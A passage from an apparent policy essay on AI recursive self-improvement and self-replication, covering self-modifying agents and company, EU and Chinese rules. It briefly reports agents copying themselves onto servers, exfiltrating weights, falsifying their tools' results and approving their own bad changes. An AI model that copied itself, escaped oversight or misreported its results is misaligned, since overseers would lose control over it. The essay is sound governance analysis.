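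Bai and colleagues compared repairing a program with rewriting it from scratch. Repair produced the better version in all eight controlled campaigns, but against the best of several rewrites it won only five and lost three. Most of the advantage came from having the old version to build on, and feedback about how that version had performed added only a little. The model that wrote the programs kept the same weights, prompts and tools throughout, so improvements to the program did not make the model any better at writing programs. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this, although they put "RSI" in the system's name.

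### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

The system starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration it selects an agent from an archive, usually one with a high score and few offspring. That agent studies its own test logs, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into its own code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The agent must still be able to edit code because otherwise it could not repair a damaged editing tool.

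The weights of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to view files by line and replace particular strings. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

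Picking the best of many agents on a test can exaggerate the gain on that test. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried each winner on the test that its run had not used. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20%.

For recursive self-improvement, it matters more whether better agents were also better at improving agents. In a comparison run, the original agent wrote every modification, even to agents that had improved, and scores rose early but soon tapered off. Scores kept rising for longer when the improved agents wrote the modifications, which suggests that some of the gains also made them better modifiers.

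The comparison between the runs is not conclusive, because by the later iterations they differed in both the agent making the edits and the code it was editing. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a stricter comparison, called a swap test, in which researchers would give an early agent and a late one the same starting code and the same budget, let each improve the code, and compare the results. Of 114 studies in the paper's census of the field, 26 claimed to have produced a better improvement procedure, and only four of those compared an earlier procedure with a later one on equal terms.

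A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have continued to produce gains. They also assume that an agent which scores higher on coding tests will be better at modifying itself. Later work has questioned this assumption. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Ren and colleagues include in their survey, guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Other work has addressed a different limit, which is that the Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system from the same year called Hyperagents makes the modification procedure editable, with reported gains in several domains. An editable procedure may still not improve, so such systems need the swap test too.

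### Retraining the weights

SEAL (self-adapting language models), a 2025 method, has a model write its own training examples and then updates the model's weights on them. The method rewards the model for examples that make the retrained version perform better, so the model can learn to write more useful ones. This feedback is limited because people still design the reward and the training method. Zhou and colleagues cite SEAL's paper among work that trains models on data or feedback from AI systems, and observe that in most of this work a fixed procedure limits how much the system can gain.

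A longer trial suggests that gains from self-training depend heavily on the task. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) tested two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, over ten rounds of training that changed their weights. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, both finished well above their starting scores, though some rounds made them worse. On ScienceWorld, which involves simple science experiments, their scores fluctuated around the starting level before improving in later rounds. On a task that required searching for information to answer questions, their scores hardly changed.

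Some systems now change the scaffold and the weights in turn. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes one called MASS, which searches for a better workflow, fine-tunes the model, and then uses the updated model to do the work, propose further changes and judge them. This is a loop because the improved model helps make the next improvement. But it has run for only two cycles, and a model that judges its own changes may approve bad ones. In a study that Chen and colleagues cite, a model's internal judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

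### Four rounds on a 30-billion-parameter model

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Amazon that ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same human-built setup. One reran the baseline to measure random variation, and the other seven tried different changes to the data, settings or training schedule. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the search policy, the instructions for the next round. Nobody intervened between the initial setup and the final entry.

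The system's score on the public leaderboard rose from 0.80 to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and finally 0.86. It ranked eighth of roughly 4,000, and the best human entry scored 0.87. Gains shrank from 0.02 a round to 0.01, which may be the start of a plateau. Random variation could also explain the slowdown, because there was only one campaign and the differences were 0.01.

In the third round, the agents raised their internal score from 0.84 to 0.93, mostly by doing better on one weak category of puzzle, while the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. The search policy then shifted to seeking changes that improved the leaderboard score, even if they might lower the internal score. Shi and colleagues consider this a genuine discovery because the loop changed what counted as evidence.

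The agents had help with that discovery. Under the campaign's rules, which people wrote and no agent could change, the leaderboard was already authoritative and a gap between the two scores counted as a warning. The leaderboard also guided the choice of each new policy, so it was not an independent check by the standard Chen and colleagues use, which requires that a held-out test never influence the choices.

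The gains fed back only into the search policy. Each round began from the original model, and no trained model joined the team that planned the next round. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cautions that a revised procedure may change how a system attempts improvements without making it better at finding them. To determine whether the new policy was better at finding improvements, the researchers would have had to run a parallel fourth round under the old one.

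Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* presents the campaign as a limited form of RSI. The agents improved a different model and their own weights did not change, so the campaign fits the broad definition, in which AI contributes to better AI, much better than it fits a system improving itself. Shi and colleagues have since applied the system to models with 120 and 550 billion parameters. They say only that the process ran to completion, because they had no human result to compare it with.

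### One prompt edit under several definitions

Suppose a customer-service agent notices that it often has to write back to customers for their order numbers. It adds a line to its standing instructions telling it to ask for the number at the start, and the share of complaints it resolves rises from 60% to 70%.

| Definition or rule | Status of the edit |
|---|---|
| "Adaptation" in autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) | Adaptation, if the missing numbers were a new obstacle and nobody helped |
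| Chen and colleagues' types of change | A persistent change, in the same class as retraining the weights |
| Zhou and colleagues' scale for robots, applied to software | Self-improvement on one task, but no self-improvement if the edit lasts for a single run |
| The Chinese preprint's five levels | A low level, which depends on whether the agent chose the method |
| *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* | "Self-evolution", but not recursive self-improvement |
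| A ban on updating weights in real time | Ordinary operation |

In ARA, adaptation means coping with new obstacles without human help, whether or not the agent changes its memory, prompts, code or weights. A rogue agent whose hosting company closes its account has adapted if it finds another company, even if it has modified nothing about itself. An agent that retrains its weights to get better at spreadsheets has improved itself but has overcome no obstacle. ARA's "replication and adaptation" are the abilities that would let an agent survive on its own, so the pair differs from the copying and improvement in the Beijing clause.

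Chen and colleagues classify a change by what it affects. A correction affects only the current answer, while a persistent change to memory, prompts, code or weights affects later tasks. They have separate categories for changes to the procedure that proposes improvements and changes to the standard the system uses to judge them. Under this scheme, the customer-service agent's new sentence is closer to a retrained model than to a corrected email. The scheme helps researchers decide what evidence they need, but it doesn't rank changes by danger.

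Zhou and colleagues define six levels, from L0 to L5. At L0, a robot adjusts only within one run, or people still drive the process. At L1 and L3, the robot makes lasting changes to how it does its work, on one task or several. At L2 and L4, it also changes how it improves. L5 requires an independent evaluator to confirm that successive improvements have become more effective, and Zhou and colleagues found no published work that meets this requirement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* draws a similar distinction with fewer levels, and reserves "recursive" for systems that revise whatever produces their improvements.

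The five-level scale comes from a September 2026 preprint, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, among others. According to CNA, a system at the lowest level carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed, and at the next level it chooses how to improve itself. At later levels it also works out what information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after release. At the highest level it keeps refining the methods of improvement. An improvement must outlast a single task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one answer is not on the scale.

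These levels measure how much the system decides for itself, regardless of which layer it changes. An agent that retrains its weights by following an engineer's script could stay at the lowest level, while one that rewrites only its prompts and code could reach the highest if those contained its method of improvement. Bai and colleagues place Skill-RSI on the first three levels even though the model that writes its programs never changes. The scale is useful for describing what Kayla Blomquist of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted in Live Science, calls "a gradual handover of responsibility". But its lower levels include work that people have fully planned, so knowing that a system is "on the scale of recursive self-improvement" gives a reader very little idea of how close it is to an intelligence explosion.

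### A line at the weights

Participants in the December 2025 London meeting discussed banning systems that update their own weights in real time. There are good reasons for a rule to target weights rather than memory, prompts or code. A model's weights hold most of its knowledge and skill, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot escape the limits of its underlying model. New weights can also change a system's goals, as Salib argued, and they make earlier safety tests out of date.

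The line is also easy to check, because an inspector can compute a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the weights file and compare it with the approved version's hash. If a rule covered every layer, an agent would need approval each time it saved a note, and the person reviewing the requests would soon stop reading them.

However, scaffold changes can raise ability at least as much. Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the original scaffold and the best evolved one:

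| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Replacing the weights made no real difference with the original scaffold, while replacing the scaffold added 30 points for one model and about 40 for the other. This comparison favours scaffolds, because the researchers had deliberately made the original one very simple, which left a lot to improve. The evolved scaffold also helped OpenAI's o3-mini less, raising its score from 23% to 33%. But a rule that covers only weights would not have applied to any of the changes that the Darwin Gödel Machine made.

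Skill-RSI's programs are an even harder case, because a model had put its ability to do the task into ordinary code, which has no weights to inspect. The programs tested for reuse succeeded in 148 of 150 trials on new layouts with no model running. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a paper on systems that improve their own improvement methods, treats where a system stores a skill as a matter of cost. A developer barred from retraining a model could move much of the same work into tools and stored skills, though each task might cost more.

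Drawing the line at changes to the weights would also include unimportant ones, such as the ten rounds of retraining that left search results almost unchanged. The computer scientist Peter Bentley told Live Science that a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. He is right that hardware could limit how far the process goes. But a system might still speed up its own improvement considerably on existing machines, so the process could begin before the system can enhance its hardware.

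The definitions that require a better method of improvement come closest to what people fear about an intelligence explosion. But an inspector would find them harder to apply than a rule based on changes to the weights, because checking them requires a swap test that researchers themselves seldom run. A developer could more easily require permission for changes to the weights and repeat its safety tests whenever the scaffold has changed substantially. Testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet only in its original scaffold would have measured an agent that solved 19% of the software tasks, when the same model could already solve 59.5% with different code around it.

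## How AI companies' safety frameworks separated copying from research automation

AI companies' safety frameworks set out when to repeat safety tests and which changes to a model need extra protection. Each framework lists abilities that could make a model dangerous, sets a capability threshold for each, and describes the safeguards the company will need once a model crosses one. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each revised theirs at least once. By July 2026, all three had thresholds for automated AI research, but none had one for self-replication.

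### Anthropic's replication test

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) named two general sources of catastrophic risk, misuse and "Autonomy and replication". The second covered models that could proliferate and might act against the intentions of their designers or users.

Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe or showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". Anthropic defined these signs as a 50% success rate on a set of tasks covering the basic skills a model would need to gather resources and survive in the real world. For these tasks, Anthropic assumed that nobody would try to stop the model, so a model that passed might still have failed outside testing.

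Neither the description of the risk nor the threshold mentions AI research. Even so, one online commenter took "Autonomy and replication" to include recursive self-improvement, and worried instead that another developer might use Anthropic's models to improve its own. The broad heading made that interpretation natural, since a model that can run its own server might also be able to run its own experiments. But the test would have missed a model that excelled at research if it was very bad at renting servers.

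By its second version, in October 2024, Anthropic's policy treated automated research as a separate category. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, lists autonomous research and development, alongside weapons, as a capability that requires ASL-3 safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic divided the research category into two levels, according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the first by fully automating entry-level AI research, and the second by dramatically speeding up the growth of AI capabilities.

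The change to the replication test is harder to follow. Anthropic admits in the log that it replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests before it updated the policy, and that the old wording could be read as requiring an update first. It believed the new tasks were a better test of the benchmark already in the policy, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. In the LessWrong discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one participant examined whether Anthropic had quietly turned the old threshold into a warning level. In a test report, Anthropic had set a "yellow line" at 50% success on five such tasks, and counted a task as passed if the model completed it once in ten attempts. The participant concluded that Anthropic "didn't clearly change policy" but might have chosen a poor warning test. The length of the tasks a model can complete measures its general ability,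 and is only indirect evidence of whether it could set itself up on a rented machine.

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the last is "Automated R&D in key domains". Anthropic tests for the last one only in AI research, partly because current models are strong there and partly because faster AI research could make "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly".

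An agent that copied itself out of Anthropic's data centre might come under the misalignment threshold, which covers sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. But that threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. It fits an agent working inside an AI company or a government much better than a population of agents that hide on rented servers and that nobody relies on.

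### OpenAI's "Model Autonomy" category

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, had a single category called "Model Autonomy". A high enough score in any tracked category could block a model. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records that OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower.

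In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* split the Model Autonomy category into three, which OpenAI described as "distinct aspects of what we formerly termed Model Autonomy". AI self-improvement became a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) became a research category, and so did long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long and harmful plan without human direction. For these two, OpenAI promises to study how the harm might come about, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible.

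OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions: the path to severe harm is plausible, the ability can be measured, the threat is severe enough, the harm is impossible with older tools, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It put self-improvement on the tracked list because a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" is a separate danger that needs separate tests. It wrote that the threat models for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) and long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature".

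OpenAI's definition of ARA also covers very little. The model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, all "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". An agent that breaks into servers to copy itself, as the Palisade agents did, is using a cybersecurity capability and so falls outside the definition. That leaves agents that spread by renting computers and committing fraud, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that way. OpenAI had a good reason to avoid counting the same ability twice, but the exclusion makes it harder to write a convincing threat model for ARA.

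Replication had belonged to a category that could stop a release, but the new version of OpenAI's framework made it a research category, which could not. Some observers still thought the new version gave replication more attention, and they had a point, since OpenAI now named and defined the risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists a model's attempts to replicate itself among the "new" research categories. Fortune (2025) reports that several experts praised a "stronger emphasis on emerging threats like autonomous replication".

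OpenAI separated copying from improvement, but it merged recursive self-improvement with fully automated research. Its highest self-improvement threshold, "Critical", is a model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". One way to meet it is for a model to produce an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. A model could do this without each generation arriving faster than the one before, which the stricter definitions would count as very fast automated research without recursion. The threshold may still be sensible, because research at five times the old speed could overwhelm a company's safety staff even if it wasn't still accelerating.

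### Google DeepMind's separate domains

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 1.0, May 2024) treated "Autonomy" and "Machine Learning R&D" (research and development) as separate risk domains. A model would cross the autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents".

Both domains were about misuse by people. The company feared that someone would direct a self-copying model towards harmful work, which could then grow without the usual limits on resources. In the research domain, it feared that malicious actors would get hold of a model and use it to develop their own advanced AI. This was close to the gap the reader had found in Anthropic's policy the year before.

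Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy domain from version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that February. According to a footnote, a new section on misalignment covers most of the advanced risk, and misuse of a self-copying model would call for only modest security and no special restrictions on release. The new section addresses the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control, which Google DeepMind calls deceptive alignment. The word "autonomy" remained in the name of a research threshold, "Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1", which a model reaches by fully automating AI research at a competitive cost. A reader who compared only the headings might think the old replication threshold had moved there.

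Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) took the research domain out of the misuse section, on the grounds that badly managed research ability could weaken society's capacity to deal with AI risks of every kind. Version 3.1 (April 2026) combined research with misalignment in one domain. This pairing makes sense because a company that lets models do its AI research gives them access to the code, data and tests for later models, where a misaligned system could do lasting damage.

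Copying reappears in only one sentence of the combined domain, which says that security measures also "protect against the risk of the model exfiltrating itself", meaning that it sends its own weights elsewhere. A small change of wording also suggests concern about this risk. The 2025 version described what "an actor" with enough computing power could do with a model that automates AI research, and the 2026 version has "an actor (or AI systems)". A model that escaped with that ability could in principle build more capable models, if it also found the computing power. The company therefore had a specific reason to consider copying and improvement together, and it responded by protecting the weights more strictly.

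### Triggers and safeguards

"Security level" in the table refers to a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. Higher levels are meant to protect a model's weights from more capable attackers.

| Company and date | Copying and research | What triggers the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | One risk, though only copying has a test | 50% success on replication tasks | Protection against theft by non-state attackers, and expert testing before release |
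| Anthropic, March 2025 | Research has its own two levels | Automating entry-level AI research; dramatic acceleration | At the first level, a written case that the company has dealt with misalignment risks |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Research has a threshold, copying does not | Replacing all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or doubling the rate of progress | Security projects, logs of all AI development, alignment tests, externally reviewed risk reports |
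| OpenAI, 2023 | One category | A risk score above "medium" or above "high" | No release above "medium", no further development above "high" |
| OpenAI, April 2025, research | Separate | High: like a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: full automation, or five times the 2024 speed | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
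| OpenAI, April 2025, copying | Separate | None | Further study, and possible promotion to a tracked category |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Separate domains | Copying: running copies on rented hardware. Research: for example, tripling algorithmic progress, or full automation | Not yet assigned to particular thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Research has thresholds, copying does not | For example, twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress; full automation | Security level 3; level 4 |
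| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Research joined with misalignment | Substantial acceleration; full automation | Security level 3; level 4. Also a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

The companies' thresholds for research automation differ widely. A company that doubled its rate of progress through AI would be near Anthropic's threshold and the example Google DeepMind gave in 2025, but well below the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anthropic also requires that AI could plausibly be a substantial cause of the acceleration and that the trend seem likely to produce still greater acceleration. That last condition is closer to recursion than anything in OpenAI's threshold, although a model could also cross Anthropic's threshold just by replacing the researchers.

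In April 2026, Anthropic defined "doubling" as making as much progress in one year as in two years at the old rate. If models previously gained the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, the doubled rate is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

### Measuring a model and measuring a company

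Separating the two risks lets a company measure each in a suitable way. It can test copying before release by running one model in an isolated network. Such a test gives a much less complete picture of research acceleration, which also depends on the company's staff, processors and working methods. Google DeepMind therefore assesses its research thresholds partly from its own progress. It has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its testers to bring out dangerous weapons or hacking abilities, but it does not expect any outsider to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

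Measuring a company's pace of progress detects research automation only after a delay. OpenAI calls its fivefold speed-up a "lagging indicator" and gives the example of a new model generation every four weeks. If it waited four months to confirm that pace, it would have about four new generations by then. Its other indicator, a superhuman research agent, should appear earlier but is harder to recognise.

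In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first research level, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage instead of relying on those judgements alone. A threshold for copying would have been easier to check, because evaluators could observe whether a copy was running on another machine.

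Google DeepMind observes that protecting weights from theft helps against both misuse and the dangers of automated research, and the same protection makes it harder for a model to copy its own weights out. This shared safeguard is the best practical argument for handling the two risks together. But in its 2025 footnote, Google DeepMind thought security level 2 was enough for misuse of a self-copying model, while it recommended level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. With a single threshold, the company would have to either pay for more security than self-copying requires or accept too little for automated research.

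Even level 4 security would not slow research that the company has approved. OpenAI's halt at the Critical threshold would slow it, at least until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew its security. In version 3 of its framework, its own plans at the research threshold consist mainly of security, monitoring and review, and it treats a pause as optional. It argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while others with weaker protections continued. Google DeepMind requires a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before it releases a model or puts it to high-risk internal use, including automating AI research, but not before it develops the model further. Separating research automation from copying therefore lets companies write safeguards that limit the pace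 of research, though they have mostly written other kinds.

### Whether replication lost priority

One criticism of the split is that companies gave replication lower priority just as models were getting better at it, and the dates support this. The UK AI Security Institute measured a steep rise in models' ability to replicate between 2023 and 2025. Google DeepMind removed its replication threshold in February 2025, and OpenAI moved replication to a research category two months later. Anthropic had treated early signs of replication as a reason for stronger security when models were poor at it, but had no replication threshold in 2026, when models were much better.

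Losing the old test has little immediate effect at Anthropic, because the test would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards, and by 2026 the company already had ASL-3 protections in place for weapons risks and had promised to maintain or improve them. But if a future model could keep itself running on rented servers for months, no threshold in version 3.4 would require a response to that ability alone.

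The usual reply is that replication matters mainly in combination with other abilities. An agent that can copy itself but cannot hack, deceive people or do research is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and a company that tracks those abilities will notice the dangerous combinations. OpenAI's framework partly works this way. Its cybersecurity category warns that a model that can act autonomously for long periods and get around technical restrictions could undermine the company's efforts to control every other risk. At the High level in that category, the framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use.

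The reply is weaker where no single ability reaches its threshold. A model could fall just short of High in both cybersecurity and self-improvement but be extremely good at obtaining servers and keeping copies running. It would not trigger any required safeguard, although the three abilities together might be more dangerous than one of them at the High level. OpenAI has also not specified how well a model would have to replicate before it would track the category. Its complaint about immature threat models was reasonable in April 2025, but tests such as RepliBench have since made the ability easier to measure. The main open question now is whether replication without the other tracked abilities could do enough damage to justify tracking it.

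Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its misalignment section covered most of the advanced risk from self-copying models, but that section remained exploratory for the next 14 months. In version 3.0, the company described the misalignment thresholds as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. It added a process for accepting the risk in April 2026, along with a new kind of threshold that, according to the outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, applies before a risk becomes critical. That threshold measures stealth and the model's awareness of its own situation. Both would help a rogue copy avoid detection, but a model could have them without being able to install itself on another machine.

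The case for restoring a replication threshold is strongest when a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Weight security protects against self-copying only while the weights are secret, and the worm experiments used models that anyone could download. Google DeepMind allows an open release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Its first framework had a threshold for whether a model could maintain copies of itself on rented hardware. A test for this ability would be useful evidence for that judgement, because the company could not take the weights back once they were released.

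## How laws and treaty proposals word the two risks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could drop or demote their replication thresholds because they wrote the rules themselves. Laws are harder to change, so their wording matters more. The European Union (EU), a Chinese standards committee, and several campaign groups and policy institutes have put self-replication, self-improvement or both into official or proposed rules, but they differ on where one ends and the other begins.

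### A recital and a code in the European Union

*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act lists risks from general-purpose models, including the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. They guide interpretation but impose no duties of their own.

The recital therefore pairs copying with training other models, which don't have to be better than the model that trains them. A large model that trains a small spam filter fits this description, although the Beijing clause would allow it. An agent that rewrites its own tools, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, doesn't fit it. Human approval doesn't affect whether a system fits. The recital attributes the whole list to "international approaches" and doesn't explain why these two risks belong together.

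Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists the Act and a White House memorandum on AI and national security among texts that highlight the danger of AI "autonomously developing new, better AI". The Act's recital mentions training other models but does not describe those models as better.

The duties are in the Act's articles, and a 2025 code of practice sets out one way to fulfil them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance in other ways, and the Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. An appendix to the code's chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of such risks. The tenth is the capability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment", and the eleventh is automating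 AI research and development.

This list separates copying from automated research but groups it with self-improvement. Some cases are also hard to place. A model that designs its successor is automating research, but whether it is also improving itself depends on what "self" means. "Implementation environment" presumably means the software and machines a model runs on. If so, the July agents that falsified the results of their own tools had the tenth capability without copying or improving themselves.

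A later appendix groups the risks together again under "loss of control", which it defines as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes include self-replication, self-improvement, deception, and autonomously creating or improving AI systems. This grouping is better justified than the recital's because all these causes could lead to the same harm, and a company that looked for only one might overlook the others.

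### What a company has to do about loss of control

The Code names four risks that a company must consider for every model it covers, and loss of control is one of them. The company has to write scenarios of how this might happen, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also has to define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not continue to develop, release or use the model until it has dealt with the problem. As written, this goes further than Anthropic's policy, which treats a pause as optional. But the company sets the tiers and decides what risk is acceptable, though it must justify that decision to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models.

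Other duties fit self-replication much better than recursive self-improvement. To protect unreleased weights, a company must keep a register of every device that stores them and receive an alert if anyone copies them to a device it does not manage. These measures would help catch a model copying itself but, like the companies' own security levels, would not slow approved research.

The most useful duty for research automation requires a company to tell the AI Office, before releasing a model, how it has used that model, including to develop and evaluate other models. But the report is due only when a model goes on the market, so a model that stays inside the company might never need one. The internal research model that most of the July attackers used was of this kind. It is also debatable how far the Act applies to models that companies use only internally, partly because it exempts scientific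 research and development.

The drafters give 20 working days, or four weeks, as a suitable minimum for testing most of these risks. In OpenAI's example of runaway research, a new model generation also arrives every four weeks, so each model would be out of date by the time its tests were finished.

The Act's threshold also suits recursive self-improvement better than self-replication. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, a small piece of text. A 14-billion-parameter model, like one that copied itself in the second Fudan study, would reach the threshold only after about 119 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use for a model of that size. The drafting chairs expected the strictest rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies,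 those with the most advanced models. This is sensible for automated research, where the strongest models matter most, but the threshold would probably not cover much smaller models that can already copy themselves.

### One scale for two abilities

A company that has to turn a single heading for loss of control into tiers may miss a model that is highly capable in only one area. Suppose it scores its models from 0 to 100 on copying themselves and on AI research, and sets a tier at an average of 50. One model scores 80 on copying and 10 on research, for an average of 45, and another scores 5 and 80, for an average of 42.5. Neither reaches the tier, although the first is very good at copying itself and the second may be close to building its own successor.

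The company could avoid this by triggering the tier when either score passes 50. Both models would then reach it, but the first would need tighter control of its weights and of access to outside servers, while the second would need limits on what it may do in the company's own research. The Code allows a company to set separate tiers with separate safeguards, but doesn't clearly require it to. Since the model has to fall short of only one tier, a company could define that tier by research ability and have no unreached tier for copying.

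A regulator would therefore need at least two measurements. AISI already makes both, using one set of simplified tasks to test whether a model can replicate across computers and another to test whether it can do work that would speed up AI development.

### Copying in 2024 and improvement in 2026 in China

The Chinese texts come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. Section 3 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) classifies the risks of AI, and the last of the "ethical risks" is that AI becomes uncontrollable in the future. It might acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans, but the list does not include self-improvement.

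Grouping replication with acquiring resources makes sense, because an agent needs somewhere to run its copies. METR's scenario of rogue agents that rent their own servers also combines the two. Self-awareness fits less well, because an agent could spread without it and a regulator would have no agreed way to test for it.

For ethical risks, TC260 recommends checking training data and outputs for discrimination, and equipping AI systems in key sectors, including government departments and critical infrastructure, with effective emergency controls. These countermeasures hardly address the danger, since emergency controls in a power station would not stop an agent that had copied itself to a rented server.

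China issued the second version on 15 September 2025, after drafting it with research organisations and leading companies (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in this version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Copying connects the two concerns, because nobody can protect weights that are already public from being copied.

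Recursive self-improvement appears in the third version, from September 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, quotes the passage. TC260 wrote that AI "has demonstrated a self-accelerating trend" of autonomous learning, optimisation and recursive self-improvement. It called for vigilance because the speed and direction of development might exceed human control. TC260 may have meant the term in the broad sense, since Anthropic had written three months earlier that fully autonomous self-improvement had not arrived.

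The quoted passage does not mention copying, and it is about a trend across the whole technology, whereas the 2024 passage was about things a single system might do. A government could order a company to stop a particular system from copying itself, but to deal with a trend it would first have to measure how fast research was moving and how much of that speed came from AI. MIRI compiled its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI, so they are weak evidence of how much weight the committee gives this risk compared with others.

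### American proposals about research alone

Several American organisations have worked on recursive self-improvement (RSI) without tying it to self-replication. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines RSI as a process in which a system improves its own architecture, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The institute sees no agreement on which thresholds should trigger closer monitoring or a pause, so it wants to identify them.

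The initiative's definition is fairly strict, since it requires a compounding loop. But one of the initiative's goals is to monitor "systems that can modify their own behavior", a much broader category that includes any agent that edits its own notes file. If a legislator copied that phrase into a bill, the bill would cover most of the agents now in use.

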